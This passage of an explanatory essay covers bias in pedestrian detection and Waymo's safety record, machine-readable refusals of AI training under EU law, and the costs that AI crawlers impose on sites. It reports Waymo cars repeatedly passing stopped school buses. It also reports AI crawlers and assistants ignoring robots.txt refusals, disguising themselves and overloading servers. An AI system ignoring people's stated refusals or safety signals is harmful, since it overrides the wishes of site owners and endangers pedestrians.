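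Detection can vary with traits that pedestrians can't change, such as skin tone and age. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) sorted pedestrians in a collection of street images by skin tone and found that standard detectors did somewhat worse on people with darker skin. The time of day and objects blocking the view did not fully explain the gap. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li and colleagues (2024) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found the clearest gap by age, with the detectors missing about 20% more children than adults. An earlier version of the study also reported a gap of about 7.5% by skin tone. Both studies tested research detectors on camera images. Robotaxis also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so these figures don't directly apply to them.

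Collecting more data does not always help people who move in unusual ways. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, has described testing models for guiding automated vehicles with footage of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. In the simulation, every model drove into her. The developers then trained the models on more examples of wheelchair users, but in the retest they drove into her with greater confidence. Treviranus suspected that they had learned which way wheelchairs usually go. This is an anecdote rather than a published experiment, but it illustrates how a system can become more confident in its mistakes on rare cases as it improves on typical ones.

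### How robotaxis perform around people without beacons

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the most detailed data on driverless cars. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025). They found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes for both pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's summary, *New Study*, put the reductions at 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists.

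Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It estimates that average human drivers in the same areas would have had 93 crashes that injured pedestrians and 65 that injured cyclists over that distance. Its cars had 7 and 9 respectively, reductions of 93% and 86%.

None of these figures depends on beacons. The share of people who signal is zero in the formula for the overall miss rate, so the crash rate directly measures how well the cars protect people who send no signal. This is the best evidence that a deployer can make its cars much safer than human drivers without asking pedestrians and cyclists to carry anything.

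The human benchmark is an estimate, because police never hear about many crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human figure accordingly. Without this adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, but Waymo's count of 7 would still be about 89% lower. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

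Independent work from IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, supports the general picture. It compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and found 81% fewer injury crashes. Police-reportable crashes of all kinds were 68% less frequent overall, but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco.

Empty robotaxis complicate comparisons of injuries between driverless cars and human drivers, because a car with nobody in it has fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the share of crashes that caused an injury and estimated that empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap. Empty vehicles should matter less in comparisons of injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car.

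Waymo breaks its results down by city and type of crash, but not by the age or disability of the person hit. With only seven pedestrian injury crashes, such a breakdown could not show much. Wheelchair users or children could therefore face a higher risk even if the average is low. The results also come from a single company and provide little evidence about emergency braking in ordinary cars, which performed badly in two of the three models that IIHS tested at night.

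Self-driving cars can also fail to respond properly to signals given on pedestrians' behalf. When children are getting on or off an American school bus, its flashing red lights and extended stop arm require other vehicles to stop. Waymo cars repeatedly passed stopped buses, and schools documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

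Waymo recalled its software and said it had finished installing a fix by mid-November 2025. Most of the incidents happened after that, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The company's recall filing reported no collisions, as The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes. NHTSA opened a separate investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

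The injury data remain valid, but the violations show that a system can be very safe on average and still keep failing in one situation, even when the signal is large, bright, standardised and familiar to every human driver. They also show the value of outside observers. Counts of injury crashes leave out near misses with school buses, but the schools recorded these violations.

### What developers ask of cities and fire services

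Cities sometimes change streets to suit self-driving vehicles or the people around them. After Herzberg's death, Tempe added more signs against crossing and replaced a decorative brick path on the central reservation, which looked like a walkway, with rocks that are hard to walk on. These changes may also protect people from human drivers, but they make it harder to cross there. Uber's changes to its software, by contrast, did not require pedestrians to do anything differently.

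Developers have also wanted clearer roads. In 2016 Lex Kerssemakers, then head of Volvo's North American business, complained during a demonstration in Los Angeles that the car could not find the lane markings, and told the mayor that the city needed to paint its roads. The 2023 edition of the US manual on road signs and markings has a part on automated vehicles, which includes advice on markings they can read more easily. The Department of Transportation has also promoted the Work Zone Data Exchange, a common format for road agencies to publish the location of roadworks and closed lanes. Good markings and up-to-date closure data help human drivers too, so they are easier to justify as public spending than equipment that only robotaxis can use.

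Some of the funding for connected roads already comes from government. NHTSA lists $40 million in federal funding offered in 2023 for connected vehicle technology, and prizes of up to $6 million for systems that make junctions safer. One local project, in Texas, aims to include people without devices in the network by using signs and sounds at junctions to warn them of turning buses and emergency vehicles.

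Fire crews have less time to supply information. In 2023 San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, complained that driverless cars were getting in the way at emergency scenes and her crews had to deal with them. AB 1777, a California law passed the following year, lets emergency officials send companies an electronic message marking an area to avoid. A company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or stay out. This could keep robotaxis away from a large fire, but someone has to send the message, and in the first minutes of an emergency the cars still need to recognise a fire engine, a hose or a firefighter's raised hand on their own.

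## Machine-readable refusals of AI training

Companies that train AI models on web pages generally treat an author's silence as consent, whereas Waymo's engineers try to make their cars avoid everyone in the road, whether or not a person sends a signal. Copying a drawing doesn't injure anybody, but the model may compete with the illustrator, whom the company has neither asked nor paid. EU law lets companies copy work unless its owner has properly reserved the rights to it, so European courts are now deciding what counts as a refusal.

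### How an author refuses

The oldest tool is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. Site owners have used it since 1994 to keep search engines' crawlers out of parts of their sites. An illustrator who wants people to find her through search engines, but does not want AI companies to train on her drawings, might write this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /

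User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A user agent is the name a crawler gives when it requests a page. The first two lines are a request that GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, stay away from every address beginning with a slash, which means the whole site. The asterisk in the second group stands for every crawler not named in the file. That group lets in search engines, but also the crawlers of any AI company the illustrator has never heard of. Until recently, her only remedy was to find out each crawler's name and add a group for it.

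The last group names a use, AI training, instead of a crawler. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed this shared signal on 30 October 2026, and that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said the same day that they would honour it. The group's "Disallow" line refuses training on the whole site, and its "Allow" line makes an exception for the press kit. The exception applies because the longer path takes priority when two lines conflict.

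The asterisk in robots.txt does not cover the new opt-out name, so none of a site's existing rules count as a shared refusal (Sasson 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). A file without the new group states no preference. The group does not restrict crawling, so a company that respects it may still download the page but not train on it. Microsoft will start honouring the signal on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months" and describes the effort as voluntary. Until then, an illustrator who wants to refuse training needs the old rules as well as the new one, and neither will stop a crawler whose operator ignores the file.

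An artist can also put a refusal in the page itself. In 2022 the art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced a "noai" tag, which sits in a page's hidden header and can cover a single artwork. The tag works only if companies program their crawlers to look for it.

The *TDM Reservation Protocol* (TDMRep) is a format that publishers and engineers designed for European law on text and data mining (TDM). The site owner sets a value called "tdm-reservation" to 1 to refuse mining or 0 to permit it. The value can go in a file at a fixed address on the site, in the information the server sends with each page, or in a tag on the page. The owner can add a link to licensing terms to show that permission is negotiable. The refusal covers every kind of mining, so a publisher who uses it to keep out AI companies also refuses a firm that only wants to count how often newspapers mention inflation.

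### Copies posted elsewhere

All of these signals apply to a location, either a site or a page. Suppose the illustrator sells a drawing to a magazine and a reader posts it on a forum. A crawler that visits the forum checks the forum's robots.txt, which only the forum's owner can edit. An AI company could therefore obey the robots.txt on the illustrator's own site and still train on her drawing.

Other signals belong to the work and can travel with it, though each can get lost on the way:

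| Refusal | Where it sits | Who can set it | Does it reach a copy on another site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt or TDMRep file | The website | The site's owner | No |
| Page tag | The page | The site's owner, or the author if the platform allows it | No |
| Metadata in an image file | The file | The author | Only if everyone who handles the file keeps the metadata |
| Registry of works | A separate database | The author | Only if software recognises the copy |
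| Canary string | The text itself | The author | Only if the copy includes the string |

Photographers can write a refusal into an image file using IPTC PLUS, a metadata standard for pictures, or C2PA, a standard for recording where media came from. But *On Opting Out of Copyright* (Nottingham, 2024) points out that websites often strip metadata to make pages load faster or to protect people's privacy. This can remove the refusal unintentionally.

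A registry avoids this by storing the refusal separately from the work. The start-up Spawning built one where artists could search a large training set for their pictures and ask for their removal, and Stability AI agreed to respect these requests for a later version of its image generator. A registry that lists web addresses misses copies on other sites, as robots.txt does. One that stores a digital fingerprint of each image can find those copies, though heavy editing may prevent a match. A registry also needs a way to check ownership, or strangers could withdraw work that isn't theirs.

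Researchers who write tests for AI models put a *canary string*, a long random string, in every file of the test and ask developers to exclude from training any document that contains it. They do this because a model trained on the answers will get a misleadingly high score. Outsiders can also use the string to check for leaks, because it appears nowhere else. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, its training data almost certainly included a document containing it. A model that can't complete the string might still have trained on the test, since models do not memorise everything and the filter misses copies that leave out the string.

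BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, carries a canary string, a signal that AI researchers designed for one another to help keep the tests out of training data. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that parts of BIG-bench had still got into the training data by accident, and it left the collection out of its results.

Ordinary authors could in principle hide similar strings in their own work to find out who has copied it. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus et al., 2024) tested such strings, or "traps", on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Medium-length traps that appeared 100 times in the training data were undetectable. Long ones that appeared 1,000 times were detectable, but the test ranked a trap from the training data above one that wasn't in it only about three times in four. Few authors could repeat a passage a thousand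 times in their work, and a company could remove the repeats.

### What EU law requires of a refusal

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines broadly as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works for scientific purposes, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access copy works for other purposes, unless the owner has refused. Under Article 4(3), the owner must have "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content that is public online (quoted in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The TDM opt out in the EU*, 2025).

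The words "such as" suggest that other means might be acceptable. But Recital 18, in the directive's explanatory preamble, says that only machine-readable means are appropriate for public online content, and then gives a website's terms and conditions as an example. Those are normally written in ordinary prose, so each side can cite the recital.

In the leading case, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit organisation that had downloaded one of his photographs in 2021 while compiling LAION-5B, a public dataset of image links and captions that others have used to train image generators. LAION downloaded the photograph to check whether its caption matched the picture. The photograph was on a stock photo site whose terms of use, written in English, prohibited automated programs from taking content.

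At the 2024 hearing, LAION argued that a refusal should use a standard format such as robots.txt. Kneschke's side replied that plain digital text was readable enough and that most authors lack the technical knowledge to use special formats, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Machine readable or not* (2024). The Hamburg district court decided for LAION under the research exception, but suggested in passing that the plain-language terms might well count as machine-readable. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Kneschke vs. LAION* described that suggestion as contrary to the prevailing view.

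Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. This time the court found that Article 4 also covered the copying, because the refusal did not meet its test. The test requires that software can interpret the text of a refusal as well as capture it, so that an automated process leaves the reserved content alone. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* stresses that the court applied this test to the technology of late 2021, before language models that could interpret such clauses were widely available. The post doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025.

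Kneschke also had the burden of proof, and he failed to show that software could have interpreted the clause in 2021, according to *Text and data mining for AI training* by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A photographer is badly placed to prove this, because the people who know what a crawler could do in a given year are mostly those who build crawlers. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

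In October 2024 an Amsterdam court held that a refusal must be in machine-readable form, such as metadata or tags, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). But in October 2025 a Danish court accepted a prohibition in a website's data policy. According to *Denmark this ruling is important*, by the blogger p4sc4l, an appeal court has since reversed that ruling because almost everything on the web would be machine-readable if a machine only had to be able to open the file.

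### Is a special format still necessary?

Language models can now be used to check whether a website's terms forbid AI training. It seems inconsistent for a company to sell software that reads contracts while claiming that its crawler can't interpret "no AI training". If plain-language refusals counted as machine-readable, an author could refuse by writing a sentence, without most of the skill now needed to signal a refusal.

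The processing would not cost a large company much. Suppose it checks the terms of 100 million sites, each about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), with a small model that costs $0.10 per million tokens:

100,000,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.10 = $50,000

These figures are invented but plausible. The company would have to repeat the exercise as terms changed. The cost would be negligible for a frontier developer but might matter to a volunteer project or a university group.

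Ambiguity is a more serious difficulty. The clause in Kneschke's case did not mention text and data mining, so a reader had to work out whether a ban on automated programs included it. "For personal use only" is even harder to interpret. LAION argued on appeal that a refusal should count only if software can find, interpret and classify it without risk of error. That standard is too demanding, because people also make mistakes in robots.txt, and a company could leave out any site whose terms it finds unclear. It would then lose some data that the owners would have been happy to share.

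*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that feed widely used training sets. It found that in C4, a large collection of English web text, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the text, while sites' terms of service restricted crawling for about 45%. Many of those terms are general bans on scraping and may not have been written with AI in mind. Still, a rule that recognises only special formats would disregard many written objections.

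Even a crawler that reads well will read the forum's terms, not the illustrator's, when it finds the illustrator's drawing on a forum, and authors who have written no refusal remain unprotected. A fixed code is also clearer for both sides when the author knows how to use it. Current models read well enough to justify accepting plain-language refusals, but there is still good reason to offer a standard format.

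### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company

The EU's highest court may soon address some of this in its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian news publisher Like Company sued Google over the use of its articles by the Gemini chatbot. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, gave his view on 3 November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which the judges do not have to follow.

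The Advocate General recommends that the Court decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing indicates that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discusses the subject anyway, but warns that on hypothetical matters he will sometimes "express a provisional view only". His provisional view is that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works, as the Court's press release, CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), confirms.

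*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar names robots.txt as a common way to refuse and also accepts Google-Extended, the name that sites use in robots.txt to keep their content out of Gemini. Even a reservation in the terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it. This resembles the Hamburg test, but it favours authors more each year because it depends on what current crawlers can understand. It doesn't settle who must prove that crawlers reliably understand a reservation.

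Szpunar suggests that authors check whether companies respect refusals by reading the summaries of training data that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of large models. In the official template, most providers are asked to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A small portfolio site could be missing from that list even if the company copied the whole site.

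Szpunar treats the absence of a refusal differently when a chatbot retrieves an article to answer a question. He rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open implicitly agree to this use (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). One of his reasons is that Google uses the same crawlers for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a publisher's site appears in search results. On this reading, a publisher that has posted no refusal has left its articles open to training but has not agreed to let a chatbot reproduce its wording.

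He also says that the power to block crawlers gives publishers a "strong bargaining position". In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition scholar Schrepel (2026) thinks this conflicts with the point about search. A publisher that blocks the crawler may lose most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. Google-Extended avoids this problem because it does not affect a site's place in search results. But as Sasson notes, it covers both training and the live retrieval of pages for answers in the Gemini app, and Google offers no way to refuse training while still allowing retrieval.

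### Attempts to agree on one signal

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, created a working group on AI preferences in January 2025. By June the group thought it had nearly finished, but a last call for comments in September brought fundamental objections, which the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes. The main one was that AI is a technique, and publishers care about what a company does with their pages rather than which technique it uses. Search engines use AI throughout, so a publisher who refused "AI" might unintentionally refuse search as well.

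The editors responded with a vocabulary of purposes. Its categories included training foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots), using a page in an AI system's answers, and "search", which covered answers that link to the page and show only verbatim excerpts. A newspaper could use these terms to accept search results but refuse summaries that replace its articles.

By December 2025, the draft vocabulary of the IETF's AI Preferences group defined only two terms, and neither was close to consensus, according to the second part of Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2*, whose author helps to edit the draft. The group's page, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, gave August 2026 as the target for a proposed standard, but in September *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) was still a draft, in its eighth revision. A companion draft on how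 to attach preferences to web content had expired.

Other organisations have produced their own vocabularies. The internet services company Cloudflare extended robots.txt with separate choices for training, AI answers and search. A group of mostly American publishers released Really Simple Licensing, which directs crawlers to a file of terms and prices. An author who picks one of these cannot be sure that a given crawler will recognise it.

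Kelley's shared signal is partly a way around this delay. Cooper (2026) complained in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that much of the coverage left out the signal's relationship to the unfinished standards work. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, Alex Springer of the publishers' standards coalition SPUR called the companies' joint support for an unreviewed draft "the antithesis" of the standards process. He also objected that the draft, as he reads it, treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. The draft describes silence as no preference, but under Article 4 a company may mine any lawfully accessible work whose owner hasn't reserved the rights, so in Europe silence has much the same effect as permission.

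Meta has not committed to the signal. The companies that have committed have not promised to stop buying material scraped by other firms or using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for publishers, called the signal "window dressing" for that reason, though he saw some value in it as one more control. The signal does replace a growing list of crawler names with three lines of text, which helps small sites most.

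The European Commission could make it mandatory to respect signals that are now voluntary. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting refusals, and the Commission has consulted on a list of protocols that they would have to recognise. The consultation closed on 23 January 2026, according to the law firm CMS. The Commission also ordered a study of whether a central registry of refusals is feasible. In October, Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences, told the Commission that there was still no agreed standard and little respect for existing tools (*Key Issues*, 2026). It proposed that the EU develop both a standard and a registry.

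### How many artists know about the tools

The best evidence on artists comes from *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo, Shan et al., 2025), which surveyed 203 professional artists. Of these, 96% wanted a tool that would discourage AI crawlers, and nearly 80% had already tried to keep their work out of training data, but about 60% were not familiar with robots.txt. Some had resorted to posting less work or only low-resolution copies.

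Artists who knew about robots.txt often couldn't change it. The researchers found that more than three quarters of artists' websites ran on third-party services, most of which do not let customers edit the file. Squarespace, a popular website builder, offers a simple switch that blocks AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists using it had turned it on. For the artists surveyed, the absence of a refusal was therefore poor evidence of consent. The survey covered professionals, most of whom worry about AI, so it probably overstates awareness among hobbyists, and it provides little evidence about writers or musicians.

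Large publishers, by contrast, employ people to maintain their sites. Longpre and colleagues found that robots.txt restricted more than 28% of the text from the most actively maintained sources in C4, over five times the share for C4 as a whole. Most of the increase in restrictions came within a single year. The organisations that use these tools therefore tend to have staff and lawyers, and could probably negotiate a licence as well.

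### The burden of refusing and the burden of asking

Copyright normally requires anyone who wants to use a work to get permission and be able to prove it. Nottingham, who has long experience with web standards, argues that an opt-out from AI training reverses this burden. The author must now find the misuse and show that a refusal was in place whenever a crawler visited. Search engines and archives only sample the web from time to time, so their records can't prove that a refusal was always in place. An AI company can plausibly reply that it saw no refusal when it crawled the site, or that it got the work somewhere else. Authors also can't search a finished model for their work, so they have to rely on what the company discloses. Nottingham accepts that there may be policy reasons for the change, such as encouraging innovation, but thinks it is wrong to deny that power has shifted.

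Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who left a senior post at Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, argues in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024) that no opt-out scheme can reach all the copies of a work that other people have posted. He also argues that most authors will miss their chance to refuse, and that the paperwork is hardest on individuals and small businesses. A good shared signal would reduce the paperwork but do little about the copies. PACE, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, similarly notes that the exceptions put the onus on copyright holders and provide no payment. A European Parliament committee report called opt-out systems often impractical, according to Baker Botts' *EU Committee on Legal Affairs Issues Report on Generative AI and Copyright*.

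Developers reply that asking first would not work at the scale of the web. LAION-5B contains nearly six billion pairs of images and captions, so an administrative cost of one euro per item would total almost six billion euros, not counting any payments to owners. Many owners are also impossible to trace. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) calls a duty to license every item a major barrier and defends the EU's opt-out as a compromise, provided that refusals follow a clear standard. Biga adds that copyright still applies to what a model produces, so authors keep some protection even if they can't control training. That helps an author whose text a chatbot repeats, but not one whose style it imitates or whose market it takes without copying any particular work.

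Some advocates of open access worry instead that strict permission rules could shut out researchers, libraries and small developers while the largest companies buy the licences they need. Longpre and colleagues warned that the spread of restrictions also affects academic work and archives, because the signals often do not distinguish them from commercial training. Creative Commons wants a broader research exception that contracts cannot override, along with a levy to support a shared fund for open information.

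Several arrangements, including a levy, need neither a refusal from every author nor a separate contract for every work. Collecting societies already license music to thousands of bars and radio stations without negotiating over each song. As Schrepel notes, Szpunar acknowledges in his opinion that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs and that a tariff may be preferable where they are high. The main problems with these schemes are how to divide the money and what to do about authors who want to refuse altogether.

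Developers can also train on works that are already free to use. Kandpal and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text for *The Common Pile v0.1* and trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it. These models performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which were trained on ordinary web data with similar computing power. The two Common Pile models were far weaker than today's leading systems, so the result shows that developers can build useful models without relying on an opt-out, but not whether they can build the strongest models that way.

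In December 2024 the British government proposed an opt-out as its preferred option, which would allow commercial training on any lawfully accessible work unless the owner had reserved it. Of the 11,520 responses to its consultation, 3% supported this option and 88% wanted companies to need a licence in all cases. These figures don't measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and creative organisations had campaigned hard. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option.

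British law currently protects authors even if they have not refused AI training, because it has no general exception for commercial training. But it covers only copying that takes place in the United Kingdom. In 2025, Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it lacked evidence that the training had happened there.

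## What outsiders pay when crawlers and AI agents ignore the signal

A site owner can write a refusal in robots.txt in a few minutes. If a crawler's operator ignores it, the owner has to pay for the computing that serves the crawler, and then for defences to keep it out. Even sites that welcome copying can face these costs, because a crawler that takes only free material can still overload a server.

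*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) describes fast-growing demand since early 2024 for content from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Demand grew especially for its 144 million openly licensed images, videos and other files. The total bandwidth used to download such files rose by 50% in a little over a year, which Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* attributes to AI crawlers.

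Bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Slides that Wikimedia staff presented to internet researchers explain the difference. People tend to read the same popular pages, so Wikimedia keeps copies of them in caches, which are stores close to readers that can answer a request cheaply. Crawlers visit every page, including obscure ones that no cache holds, and those requests go on to the main data centre. Assuming that both percentages describe the same visits, a rough calculation compares the two groups:

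(65 ÷ 35) ÷ (35 ÷ 65) ≈ 3.4

A bot's page view generated about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. This figure covers bots of every kind, including search engines, so AI companies are responsible for only part of the load. Much of the load is also avoidable, because Wikipedia offers its content as bulk downloads. Willison (2025), a software developer, says there is "really no excuse" for crawling the site instead.

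### What crawlers cost smaller sites

Smaller organisations have fewer staff to absorb the work. Drew DeVault runs SourceHut, a site where programmers store and share code. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, DeVault (2025) estimated that he spent 20% to 100% of his working time in any given week holding off AI crawlers. A maintainer of kernel.org, the home of the Linux kernel, posting as Ryabitsev-Prime, backed up this account from his own experience.

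The crawlers requested some of the pages that take the server the most work to build, such as those that show who last changed each line of a file, which require it to go through the file's history. *Artificial Intelligence Should Bear Responsibility for Its Costs* quotes a passage from DeVault's post describing crawlers that ignored robots.txt and came from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly home internet connections. Each address made no more than one request in any period he measured. Limiting how many requests one address can make is a common defence, but it cannot stop a crawler that uses each address once.

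Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* reports an early 2025 survey of 43 institutions with online collections, run by the GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works with museums and libraries. Of these, 39 had seen more traffic and 27 blamed AI bots, according to daily.dev's *Bots are overwhelming websites with their hunger for AI data*. In the worst cases the servers failed and nobody could see the collections, as 404 Media's *AI Scraping Bots Are Breaking Open Libraries, Archives, and Museums* reports. The survey shows that the problem extends well beyond a few programmers' sites, but not how common overload is among museums in general, because institutions with a problem were probably more likely to answer.

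Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in 2024 that a single crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in one month, costing the site more than $5,000 in bandwidth charges. In August 2026, SourceHut (2026) was still blaming AI crawlers for outages, and said AI had also sharply raised the price of the hardware SourceHut needs.

### How often crawlers obey robots.txt

Measurements of whether crawlers obey robots.txt are mixed, although DeVault wrote that anyone who thinks these crawlers respect it is far removed from reality. *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, the study that also surveyed artists, tested compliance with two websites, one that refused all crawlers with an asterisk and one that refused AI crawlers by name. It recorded which crawlers visited between September 2024 and March 2025, and separately prompted AI assistants to fetch pages. Most crawlers run by large companies obeyed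 the file, but most of the assistants did not.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tracked 130 bots on a university's websites for 40 days while the researchers changed the robots.txt rules. Under the strictest rule, which closed the whole site, they measured compliance as the share of a bot's requests that went to the robots.txt file. A bot that read the file and left scored 1, and one that read it and then took nine pages scored 0.1. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, so they were most likely to break the full ban, which matters most to authors who don't want their work crawled. Crawlers that collect data for search marketing complied best, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers.

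The two studies' findings on assistants therefore differ, perhaps because the first study included many small third-party ones. Companies' public statements did not reliably predict whether their bots complied. PerplexityBot, an AI search company's bot, complied fairly often although its operator had said it would not respect the file, while BrightEdge, a marketing company's bot, rarely complied despite a promise to do so.

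TollBit, which sells AI companies paid access to publishers' pages, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt on its customers' sites rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits if publishers worry about scraping, and its customers are not typical of the web. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, a November 2026 study of how start-ups treat AI crawlers, describes compliance as varying by type of bot, but still relies on the university study for that account.

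Bots that hide their identity make all these measurements less reliable. An operator can give its crawler any name, including that of a web browser or another company's crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, note that such impersonation explains some of the apparent disobedience by AI bots. A site's owner may therefore blame OpenAI for someone else's crawler. But a study of bots that identify themselves will miss the kind DeVault describes, so its compliance rates probably overstate how often crawlers as a whole comply.

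Disguised bots can mislead large sites too. In May 2025 Wikipedia received unusually heavy traffic, mostly from Brazil, that appeared to come from people. The Wikimedia Foundation revised its bot detection in response and found that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier, according to a report quoted by FlowingData. The foundation attributes the fall to social media and to search engines that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text. With fewer visitors, Wikipedia has fewer potential donors and editors.

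### Puzzles, blocks and logins

DeVault announced in *You cannot have our user's data* (2025) that SourceHut had put parts of its service behind Anubis, a free program that makes each visitor's browser do a small calculation before it can see a page. This kind of check is called *proof of work*, and it has four steps:

1. The server sends the browser a random string of text.
2. The browser adds a number to the text and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string of digits.
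3. The browser tries one number after another until the output begins with a set number of zeros.
4. The server checks the answer with a single calculation and gives the browser a pass, usually valid for several days.

Each digit has 16 possible values, so finding an output that begins with *d* zeros takes 16^*d* attempts on average. The table assumes that an old phone makes 100,000 attempts a second and a crawler's server makes 10 million:

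| Zeros required | Average attempts | Old phone | Crawler's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.7 seconds | 0.007 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 2.8 minutes | 1.7 seconds |

A puzzle hard enough to deter the crawler would make the site unusable on an old phone. At a difficulty of five zeros, a crawler that solved a new puzzle for each of a million pages would need about 29 hours of computing on one server, which costs a few dollars. Proof of work has helped mainly because many crawlers cannot run the puzzle's code at all, and that advantage may not last. Codeberg, another code-sharing site, reported in August 2025 that some AI crawlers had become able to solve Anubis's puzzles.

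People who turn off JavaScript, often for security or privacy, may also fail the check because the puzzle runs in that programming language. Archives that the site's owner has not exempted and readers with very simple browsers may fail it too. The Free Software Foundation has objected to Anubis on principle, comparing it to malware because it makes visitors' computers do calculations the visitors did not ask for.

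Site owners can also block traffic from a single address, a hosting company or a whole country, or pay a firm such as Cloudflare to decide which visitors look like bots. In the GLAM-E survey, such services brought some relief where robots.txt had not. But when crawlers use home internet connections, blocking those connections also blocks the people who live there. In 2025 an administrator of the Fedora Linux project blocked all of Brazil from one of its services after narrower measures failed.

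Logins are harder for crawlers to get past, because the owner can suspend an account that downloads too much. They also take the most time from readers, intrude most on their privacy, and usually remove the pages from search engines. Asking readers to register defeats part of the purpose of putting a public archive online. SourceHut's terms explicitly allow automated collection for archiving and open-access research, and a defence that blocks researchers along with AI companies takes that permission away in practice.

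*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* cites a small but growing number of sites that explicitly invite AI crawlers, presumably because their owners hope chatbots will mention their products. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than sites that spread misinformation do. When crawlers obey these refusals, AI systems may end up with less reliable material, so successful refusals can also harm the public.

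### Altering pictures to mislead a model

Artists who post on other people's platforms usually cannot install any of these defences. They can instead use Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago that changes the picture itself. Someone can imitate an illustrator by further training an existing image generator on a few dozen of her drawings, and Glaze's changes are meant to make that training fail.

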